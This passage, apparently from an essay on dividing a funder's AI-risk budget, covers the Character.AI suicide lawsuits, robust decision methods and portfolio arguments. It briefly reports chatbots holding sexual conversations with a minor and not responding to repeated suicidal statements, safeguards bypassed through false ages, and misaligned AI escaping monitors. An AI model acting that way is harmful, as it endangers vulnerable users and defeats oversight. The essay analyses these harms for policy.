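The shuttle comparison is generous to AI forecasters. As Price and Connelly acknowledge, the shuttle engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, but nobody has yet designed the future AI systems that forecasters worry about. Price and Connelly's rule also doesn't specify how improbable a catastrophe must be before it can be set aside, and without some limit the rule leads back to fanaticism.

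*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) bases the argument on timing. It argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and compares extinction from AI with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. It adds that if the executives who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk believed that existing models or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. That is a fair challenge to the executives, but research can take years to produce anything useful, so a funder may need to start long before the danger is imminent. Models have also improved a great deal since May 2023, so a risk that was not urgent then may be urgent now.

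### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to AI-generated characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations, many of them sexual, with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. The parents of Juliana Peralta, who was 13 when she died in November 2023, also sued in September 2025.

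The fullest account of what the company knew is the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a separate suit in January 2026. It presents only one side's case, and parts are redacted. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google held back over safety concerns. The attorney general alleges that they knew about those concerns and launched a similar product anyway. The complaint's chronology is inconsistent, since it gives 2021 as the company's founding year but has the founders leaving Google to start it after a controversy in June 2022.

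Shazeer's interviews, both given before either child died, are better evidence. In January 2023 he predicted that the product would help people who were "lonely or depressed", so he expected vulnerable users. That April, he said that large companies worried about launching "products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI launches on the web |
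| May 2023 | The mobile app launches |
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta dies |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues. The same day, the company announces a pop-up that refers users to a crisis line if they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm |
| December 2024 | The company restricts which characters minors can use and announces more prominent disclaimers |
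| March 2025 | The company starts giving parents figures on their children's use, but not the content of the chats |
| November 2025 | The company withdraws open-ended chat from users under 18 |

Some of these safeguards needed no research. Software that displays a telephone number when it recognises a phrase is simple, and the company could have included it at launch, 25 months before announcing it. According to a *60 Minutes* investigation that the attorney general cites, Juliana said 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app never alerted her parents or sought help. Garcia says the platform had no way to protect her son or notify an adult.

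Other safeguards are harder to build. In November 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media warned that chatbots miss signs of a mental health crisis and fail to connect several symptoms. Checking ages is also difficult. After the company announced its restrictions on minors, *60 Minutes* researchers registered with a false age. They also clicked past the suicide-prevention message to continue their chat. Nobody can know whether an earlier pop-up would have saved either child.

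A research funder could probably have made the most difference by supporting outside testing. Common Sense Media published a risk assessment of Character.AI in April 2025, after both deaths. A similar assessment in early 2023 would have needed only testers with accounts, and could have warned parents and put pressure on the company.

Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's suit proceed in May 2025. According to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025), she found that the companies had not explained why a language model's output is speech. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her saying the claim arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The ruling did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death. A jury may never decide that question, because WTKS's *Character.AI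 Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with a teenager's family.

In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) also points to the company's trouble earning revenue.

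### Learning from failure

Researchers get feedback when they work on present harms. Soon after Character.AI introduced its parental reports, journalists found that a child could avoid them by changing the email address on the account. AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A developer can fix such a fault, and anyone can repeat the test. A funder working on catastrophes could support a useless method for decades, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether the method works.

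Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a similar argument about the design of AI systems. According to Jaiswal's summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do any task, and that engineers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Character.AI supports the claim about testing, because the company offered it as entertainment but people used it for romance and therapy.

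Feedback from real harm can be slow and terrible. Almost a year passed between Juliana's death and the safeguards of October 2024, and a second child died in between. For a catastrophe, the equivalent lesson would come after a million deaths. Researchers can get some feedback without a catastrophe, for example by testing in a laboratory whether a monitor catches a model that breaks its instructions, but they still have to guess how well the result would apply in a real emergency. The feedback argument is therefore a good reason to expect less from each dollar of catastrophe research, but it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

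### Redress for people already harmed

Garcia told the senators that her son's death was "completely preventable". If she is right, she has a claim on someone, and that claim doesn't shrink because more strangers might die later. Loi and colleagues defend ethical frameworks in which "violations of basic rights cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere". On this view, a calculation of expected loss leaves out what matters most. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of Juliana and Sewell come to $20 million, about a forty-fifth of the losses from AI-related scams that the FBI recorded in 2025. Few people would conclude that protecting children from chatbots deserves only a forty-fifth of the effort spent on stopping scams.

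But future victims also have rights, and a developer that recklessly exposes people to a risk of death arguably wrongs them even if no one dies. Someone who holds a rights-based view can therefore condemn both frequent moderate harms and rare catastrophes without ranking one above the other.

It also matters who owes the redress. A duty to make amends normally falls on whoever did the wrong, which here would be Character.AI, perhaps together with Google, and not a foundation that had no part in it. Garcia's own requests fit this. She asked Congress to:

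- preserve companies' legal liability
- ban romantic or sensual chatbot output for children
- require age checks, safety tests and crisis protocols
- give parents access to their children's data (the company had withheld some of her son's last messages as trade secrets)
- stop companies from using free speech as a defence for exploiting children
- keep investigating the industry

Only the age checks, tests and protocols need much research. State officials have also acted on present harms. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harm to minors in August 2025, and 42 demanded specific safeguards that December.

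The argument from redress is therefore strong for an AI company's own budget and much weaker for a charitable research fund. It still has some force for the fund, because liability does not always produce redress. Compensation cannot undo a death, and people with claims against a bankrupt company may recover very little.

### Who sets the priorities

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the priorities in the pause letter benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind it, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. Loi and colleagues report that in 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators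 leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence that the funder had access to a senator's office, but not that the fellow changed the senator's priorities.

People who bear a harm should have a say in what others do about it, and they often know things that funders do not. A parent, for example, would probably have asked about crisis alerts before a grantmaker did. But people given that say might not put present harms first. Someone who has lost a relative to a pandemic may want the money spent on preventing the next one. The case for including affected people also applies to catastrophes, since a large enough one could harm almost everyone alive, and very few of those people sit on a foundation's board.

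### Companies' interests

Gebru and Torres make the most sweeping claim about motives. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and believe the same ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-like abilities. The page for DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement of "using the language of 'safety'" to evade accountability. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres think this language lets companies pose as guardians of humanity's future while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

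Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. An idea's history is poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a reader can accept it while rejecting all seven ideologies that the label covers.

A narrower and more convincing claim is that AI companies have a financial incentive to favour attention to future catastrophes over present harms. Loi and colleagues observe that longtermists concentrate on "risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns". If AI remains controllable, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Lawsuits over present harms, such as those against Character.AI, cost companies money now. Talk of extraordinary future AI can also help to sell today's products, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*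 calls such claims "examples of brilliant marketing".

A funder should therefore be wary when a company tells it where the danger lies. This includes a company that plays down catastrophes, since it may do so because it expects strict rules on its most powerful models. Price and Connelly would disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on those people's credibility. A financial interest does bear on credibility, but many of the scientists who warn of catastrophe work at universities. Nature's headline also implies that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present harms, which is a separate, empirical claim.

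The point about incentives can also support putting catastrophes first. If companies lose money over present harms but not over catastrophes, they already have a commercial reason to prevent present harms. Work on catastrophes would then need outside funders most.

### All-moderate spending in the invented problem

If the funder spends all $100 million on moderate harms, it prevents $57.5 million of loss a year, however likely a catastrophe is. The table compares this with spending it all on catastrophes, and shows the division that would be best if the funder knew the true probability of a catastrophe.

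| Yearly probability of catastrophe | All to moderate harms | All to catastrophes | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $57.5 million | $693 million | Everything to catastrophes |
| 0.1% | $57.5 million | $69.3 million | $67 million to catastrophes, $33 million to moderate harms |
| 0.001% | $57.5 million | $0.7 million | Everything to moderate harms |

Spending everything on moderate harms is best only in the 0.001% scenario, where it prevents about 80 times as much loss as spending everything on catastrophes. The funder gives that scenario a 45% credence. If the evidential argument is that catastrophes are very unlikely, it depends on that credence. If the argument is that nobody can justify any probability, it gives the funder no reason to plan for the 0.001% scenario in particular.

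The feedback argument can change the best split without changing any probability. If catastrophe research achieves only half as much as the set-up assumes, because researchers can't tell which methods work, the average A for catastrophes falls from about $100 million to about $50 million. The best split then gives catastrophe research less than $1 million.

The arguments about who sets priorities and whom to believe also do not depend on the 0.001% figure. They affect who should estimate the numbers in the table, and a different group might produce higher or lower estimates.

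A company that has harmed its users owes them redress whatever the probability of catastrophe, even if it is 1% a year. A funder that accepted a similar duty could set aside part of its budget for moderate harms before calculating anything. Under its original probability estimates, reserving $50 million would reduce the expected loss it prevents by about 1%, from $72.4 million to $71.6 million. Reserving the whole $100 million would reduce it by about a fifth.

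## The case for choices that hold up under many estimates

The arguments for putting catastrophes first and for putting present harms first both depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Some researchers think nobody can estimate this well enough to base a budget on it. They think a funder should choose a division of effort that does acceptably well whichever estimate is right, even if another division looks better on the funder's best guess.

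### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on, or justify, one set of probabilities. Engineers and policy analysts developed methods for it. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) assess one of these methods in *Tough enough?* and describe a scale of uncertainty with several levels. At the shallow end, statistics describe the odds adequately. Further down, people can list the possible outcomes but don't understand the mechanisms well enough to give any outcome a probability. Deeper still, even the list has little scientific basis. Payment fraud is near the shallow end, since thousands of cases a year give at least a rough frequency, while a catastrophe caused by AI is much further down.

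The usual advice is to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. The objection is that the policy this selects can be terrible on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. For the hypothetical funder, raising its credence in the worst scenario from 5% to a little over 8% would shift its whole budget to catastrophes, so it can't defend its budget unless it can defend choosing 5% over 8%.

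This case doesn't apply to every decision. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the EA Forum, accepts expected-value calculations for comparing global health charities with good evidence behind them, but calls them the wrong tool for many other decisions. Robert Lempert, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues likewise recommend finding the optimal strategy when risks are well defined.

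### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out an alternative called robust decision making, which uses a computer to test options against many possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon.

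1. **List the options.** Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
2. **Generate many scenarios.** They simulated an economy in which people's energy choices affect one another. They knew some of the inputs well, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, but could give only a range for others, such as how much energy costs slow growth. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range.
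3. **Find where each option fails.** They calculated each option's regret, which is the gap between what it achieves in a scenario and what the best option would have achieved there. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if the new technology either improved with scale or taught its users something.
4. **Revise.** Analysts search the full range for cases in which the leading option does badly. They then change the options or the scenarios and repeat the analysis.

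If the invented funder spends all its money on catastrophes, it prevents less than $20 million of expected loss a year whenever the yearly probability of catastrophe is below about 0.03%. In the third step, the funder decides whether it can rule out probabilities that low, which is easier than estimating the probability itself. If it can't, it can revise the plan by keeping some money for moderate harms.

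The method's results are only as reliable as its scenarios, though. Robalino and Lempert could draw on economic data and climate science. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI might kill a million people, and running a speculative model thousands of times doesn't make it less speculative. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that the method is too recent for anyone to have seen the long-run results of decisions made with it.

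### Robust satisficing

Robust decision making shows where each option does well and badly, but someone still has to choose one. Its developers favour robust satisficing, which Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as deciding what outcome is "good enough" and then looking for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad give a precise version. Let R be the set of all probability assignments that the evidence doesn't exclude, and let t be the lowest acceptable expected value. For each option o, S(o) is the part of R in which the expected value of o is above t. The rule is then to

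choose an option for which μ(S(o)) is largest

where μ measures how much of R a set covers. An older rule, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, instead counts the assignments on which an option is the best one available.

They defend "acceptable" over "best" with an argument from voting theory that treats each probability assignment as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. The combination wins, but if someone splits it into two versions with slightly different subsidies, its supporters may divide 30–30, and the tax then wins with 40%. Under robust satisficing, voters approve every option they find acceptable, so the combination's supporters can approve both versions. This matters for budgets because a funder can divide any plan into as many versions as it likes.

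The protection works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. Lempert, Popper and Bankes define it by small regret, so that today's decision makers won't look foolish in retrospect. But regret depends on which other options are being compared, so adding a new one can make an acceptable option unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

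A harder problem is that μ itself seems to be a probability. Saying that an option is acceptable on "most" assignments requires giving each assignment a weight. If those weights are probabilities, the assignments can be averaged into a single probability, and the funder is back to maximising expected value. For example, giving the invented funder's three scenarios equal weight produces an average yearly probability of 0.37%, which is high enough to put the whole budget into work on catastrophes.

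Mogensen and Thorstad reply that if the evidence supports no single probability assignment, then no member of R is the correct one, and μ doesn't measure the chance that a given member is correct. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The reply fails if the rule counts possible futures instead of probability assignments, because exactly one future will happen. The objection matters less when some option is acceptable on every assignment, since that option gets the top score under any weighting.

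Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but that other voting methods, which need no threshold for what is acceptable, might be better than both.

### Resilience in AI policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. But they admit this forecast could be wrong, and they want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if it is.

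"AI as Normal Technology" rejects cost-benefit analysis based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate that probability. The effects of policies are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear whether a policy would help or harm. The paper's main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. If AI systems might escape human control, having only a few developers makes the systems easier to monitor. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates economic power and leaves many products with the same weaknesses. Nonproliferation also fails suddenly if someone steals or leaks a model.

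Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

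- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency rules
- direct safeguards, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading power more widely, through competition, open models and multiple regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens with AI. That is too strong in the technical sense, where an option has no regret only if it is the best one in every scenario, because money spent on an early warning system can't be spent on anything else. They acknowledge that the fourth group depends on their forecast being right, since open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready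 to change course.

They think funding is one area where compromise works, though they don't give a ratio for dividing a research budget. They ask for more research on questions that matter if AI is normal, such as how criminals actually use it. A funder can apply their test to individual grants by asking whether a project would still be useful if the funder's forecast were wrong.

### Exchanges with critics

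In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a detailed criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Its members had also written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly surpass humans. They object to Narayanan and Kapoor classing catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes enormous harm by acting against its developers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. The asteroid YR4 is an example, since astronomers once gave it a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

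The AI Futures Project denies that the two kinds of risk are so different. Skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, and facts that nobody yet knows could settle that question too. The group also worries that policymakers will hear "speculative" and act as if the risk were zero, as some people did with COVID-19 in early March 2020. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, for which there is no precise model either. That last point is convincing, because if the lack of a model is a reason to discount catastrophes, it is also a reason to discount the erosion of trust. A policy that assumes there will be no catastrophe also fails Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, because it does great harm if the assumption is wrong.

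A more serious criticism is that resilience might not work against very capable AI. The AI Futures Project compares relying on resilience to relying on a secure web connection when a national intelligence agency is trying to kill you. Defenders could use AI too, but their systems might also be misaligned. If this criticism is right, resilience is another policy that depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong".

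In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, further alignment research, and treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. They still disagreed about systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can. The *AI 2027* side expects other controls to fail against such systems, which would make alignment essential. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct.

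This agreement is good evidence that some measures make sense under very different forecasts. It is less useful for dividing a fixed budget, because people can all support an audit requirement without agreeing on what to give up for it.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI's dangers are abnormal because new abilities can emerge that surprise even the developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restricting the best models gains a few months at most before others catch up, which helps only if defenders use the time. They cite the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage. The lasting defences were better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than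 limits on who could use a computer.

They also explain why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and private organisations, and they don't think the American government is good at any of this. This weakens their case, since a policy that needs dozens of institutions to act competently isn't robust if they might not. Private funders can avoid part of the problem by paying directly for work such as testing the security of hospitals and schools. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risks. If they are right, even a funder that maximises expected value has a reason to consider resilience first.

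### Robust solutions of the invented problem

The table shows how much loss the $100 million prevents each year under five divisions, in three scenarios with different yearly probabilities of a catastrophe. The last column gives each division's largest regret, which is the furthest it falls short of the best division in any one scenario.

| Catastrophes / moderate harms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | Largest regret |
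|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing / $100 million | $57.5 million | $57.5 million | $57.5 million | $636 million |
| $50 million / $50 million | $436 million | $71 million | $31 million | $257 million |
| $67 million / $33 million | $532 million | $72 million | $22 million | $161 million |
| $89 million / $11 million | $644 million | $71 million | $8 million | $50 million |
| $100 million / nothing | $693 million | $69 million | $0.7 million | $57 million |

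Suppose the funder wants to prevent at least $20 million of expected loss in every scenario. Of the four simple divisions (spending all, none, half or two-thirds of the budget on catastrophes), only spending all of it fails this requirement. More generally, the funder can spend up to about $69 million on catastrophes and still meet it. The funder then needs some other way to choose among the divisions that pass. If it uses its original credences, it will still choose the two-thirds division, which maximises expected value, so the requirement doesn't change the decision in this case.

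Robust satisficing rejects the all-catastrophe budget because the other three simple divisions meet the $20 million floor for every possible way of dividing credence among the three scenarios. This is harsher than it looks, because the all-catastrophe budget meets the floor for more than 99% of these credences when each is given the same weight. It is also the best of the four divisions for about 87% of them, so it would win under Starr's rule.

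Minimax regret, another rule for decisions without probabilities, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Spending too little on catastrophes causes great regret if their probability is 1%, and spending too much causes regret if it is 0.001%. The two regrets are equal, at about $50 million, when the funder spends $89 million on catastrophes. But that division prevents only $8 million of loss in the mildest scenario, below the $20 million floor. The two rules therefore lead to incompatible choices, though both are presented as robust.

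Even minimax regret gives different answers depending on whether analysts measure regret in absolute terms or as a share of the best possible result. Lempert and his colleagues allow both. If the funder minimises its largest proportional shortfall, it gives only about $45 million to work on catastrophes and falls 41% short of the best result in both extreme scenarios.

### The choice of scenarios and floor

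Critics can object that these rules only move the guesswork from the probabilities to the list of scenarios. Minimax regret is especially vulnerable because it ignores credences, which gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a plausible one. If the funder drops the 1% scenario, the amount for catastrophes falls from $89 million to $16 million. If it instead adds a scenario with a 10% yearly probability, the amount rises to $99 million, however unlikely the funder thinks that scenario is.

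The floor is less sensitive to extreme probabilities of catastrophe. If the probability were zero, the two-thirds division would still prevent $21 million of moderate harm. But all three scenarios assume that work on moderate harms succeeds as planned. If the funder adds a version of the mildest scenario in which this work achieves only half as much, the half-and-half division prevents $16 million and the two-thirds division $11 million, so both fall below the floor. Only spending everything on moderate harms meets it, at $29 million. The floor then turns doubts about whether anti-fraud research works into a reason to put all the money into it, which is perverse.

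The level of the floor matters just as much. With a floor of $25 million, the two-thirds division fails, and at $35 million the half-and-half division fails too. The highest floor that any division can meet in all three scenarios is $57.5 million, and only the all-moderate budget meets it.

Defenders of robust methods can reply that expected-value calculations also need a list of scenarios, plus a credence for each. Robust decision making at least includes a search for cases that would overturn the recommendation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes also encourage participants to keep adding new options and information. A funder could publish how its preferred division performs under a range of floors and scenarios, so that others can see which assumption determines the result. That would make the guesswork easier to criticise but wouldn't remove it.

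A floor can also sacrifice a lot of expected benefit. Suppose good evidence showed that the yearly probability of catastrophe was equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. Spending everything on catastrophes would then prevent an expected $347 million in harm a year, compared with $277 million for the two-thirds division. A funder that insisted on the $20 million floor would give up $70 million a year in expectation to gain about $21 million in the milder case. Lempert and his colleagues can reply that they recommend maximising expected value when the odds are well established, and that without good evidence for those odds, nobody knows whether the floor would sacrifice $70 million.

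That answer supports using a floor, but it doesn't explain why this funder needs one. A bridge has to carry its load and a household has to pay its rent, but a foundation faces no similar failure if its grants prevent less than $20 million of loss in a year. Other people's $300 million for moderate harms will remain available whatever the funder decides. A minimum level of protection makes more sense as a goal for everyone's combined spending, or for a government responsible for the whole population, than for one donor adding to what others do.

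## The case for a portfolio

Many funders can't decide whether catastrophes or present harms matter more, so they fund some work on each. Four reasons support doing so, though people often treat them as one. First, returns diminish, so the hundredth grant in a field usually does less good than the first. Second, working in several fields teaches a funder things it can use later. Third, nobody knows which future will happen, and different futures call for different preparations. Fourth, people are unsure about moral questions, such as how much future generations count.

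A funder that correctly maximises expected value already accounts for diminishing returns, learning and uncertainty about the future. Moral uncertainty is harder to include, because it may leave the funder without a common unit of value.

### Risk and total good

Investors spread their money mainly to reduce risk. Losing everything hurts an investor more than doubling the money helps, so a mixture with the same average return but fewer extreme results is better for them. A donor may not have this reason to diversify. Suppose each of two charities has an independent 50% chance of success and, if it succeeds, would save 100 lives with the donor's whole budget or 50 with half of it. The donor saves 50 lives on average whether they split the money or give it all to one charity. Splitting lowers the chance of saving nobody from 50% to 25%, but it lowers the chance of saving 100 people by the same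 amount. If the hundredth life matters as much as the first, the donor gains nothing by splitting, and if one charity is slightly better, splitting saves fewer lives on average.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, considers the philosopher Lara Buchak's argument that a rational person may be averse to risk in a way that standard expected-utility theory doesn't allow. Snowden replies that choices about one's own welfare differ from choices about other people's, and that a donor choosing for others should maximise their expected welfare. There may still be reasons to support several charities, but he thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grantmaking institutions and not to typical individuals. Holden Karnofsky accepted risk neutrality for Open Philanthropy, which he then ran. He wrote in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that failing to do any good doesn't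 have the extra downside that going bankrupt does.

Risk aversion doesn't clearly favour a mixed budget, because its effect depends on which risk a donor wants to avoid. A donor worried about achieving nothing will prefer work on moderate harms, where some success is likely, while one worried about the world going very badly will prefer work on catastrophes, just as people insure against large losses rather than small ones.

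### Diminishing returns and learning

Karnofsky guesses that once a cause such as AI risk has tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder can choose among ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others. A tenth of the budget does five units of good in the best cause and one unit in any other. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting it all into the best cause achieves 2 × 5 = 10. Spreading loses its advantage once the best cause is nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks one cause is better by orders of magnitude.

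The invented funder's split of $67 million for catastrophes and $33 million for moderate harms came from the same reasoning, but the funder's returns diminish much more slowly than Karnofsky's. Spending $100 million on catastrophes instead of $10 million prevents about seven times as much loss.

Returns hardly fall for small gifts. *The one charity theorem* informally proves that a small donor should almost always choose a single recipient. *Philanthropic diversification*, an EA Forum entry, makes an exception for gifts that are very large or go to very small charities. Karnofsky wouldn't recommend his own approach to someone giving $100,000 a year.

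A large foundation can also learn from working in several fields. If it employs specialists in each, it can move money quickly when its views change. Fields with quick results help it test its judgement, while grants to prevent rare catastrophes give it little chance to do so.

If the funder in the invented problem could learn the true probability of catastrophe before spending anything, it could choose the best division for that probability. It would then expect to prevent about $24 million more loss a year than it does now, which is the most that learning could be worth. But a mixed set of grants is a poor way to learn the probability. Stopping fraud provides no evidence about how likely an engineered pandemic is, so a funder that wants to know should pay for research on that question.

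### Early and late AI

A field can also divide its effort among possible futures. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for two scenarios. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in the other it arrives in the 50 years after that. The field would need direct work on technical problems if AI arrived early, but a later arrival leaves time to recruit people whose careers may take decades to produce results.

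Almost everyone then thought a late arrival much likelier. But an early arrival would leave less time, so fewer people would ever work on preparing for it and each of them would make more difference. If the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, the value of a little more work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is

[p(early) ÷ p(late)] × [n(early) ÷ n(late)] × [r(late) ÷ r(early)]

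where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is all the work people will do on it before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

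This assumes that work done today doesn't change how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each field grows exponentially and that adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The value of work on the early scenario relative to the late one is then the ratio of the probabilities times the ratio of past work, or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. He thinks the truth is between the two assumptions, and concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

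The inputs were little more than guesses, with estimates of the ratio of total work ranging from 1.4 to 30. The inputs are also out of date. More than half of the 20-year window has passed, and AI has advanced so far that 0.22 now looks too low. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else had changed, early work would have the advantage in both models, by factors of 15 and 3.

All of this is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Cotton-Barratt favours more work on the early scenario because its marginal return may be high, not because he wants to be covered whatever happens. He also suspects that people avoid such work because they hate looking silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably look silly. The argument doesn't by itself favour work on catastrophes over work on moderate harms, because preventing next year's fraud also requires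 work done soon.

### Several catastrophes at once

The calculations so far assume that the return from preventing one harm doesn't depend on what people do about the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this assumption fails when projects are big enough to change how rich a society is.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption at the later date, so losing a dollar reduces welfare more when people are poor.

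| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe. Preventing each one costs 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the best policy is to prevent exactly one, because paying for it leaves people poorer, and giving up another 35% would then hurt them more than the second catastrophe would.

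Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. Society should choose the set of projects that maximises

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

where B and K are each project's benefit and cost, measured as proportional changes in utility. If society is already preventing one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second project is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. In the example, B₂/K₂ is 1.24 and 1 + B₁ is 1.67, so the second project fails.

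Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe one large project with B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones with B = 0.6 and K = 0.25 each. The large project scores highest on its own, at 1.33, and all three together score 1.37, but the two small ones without it score 1.41. Many small catastrophes can similarly make it harder to justify averting a large one.

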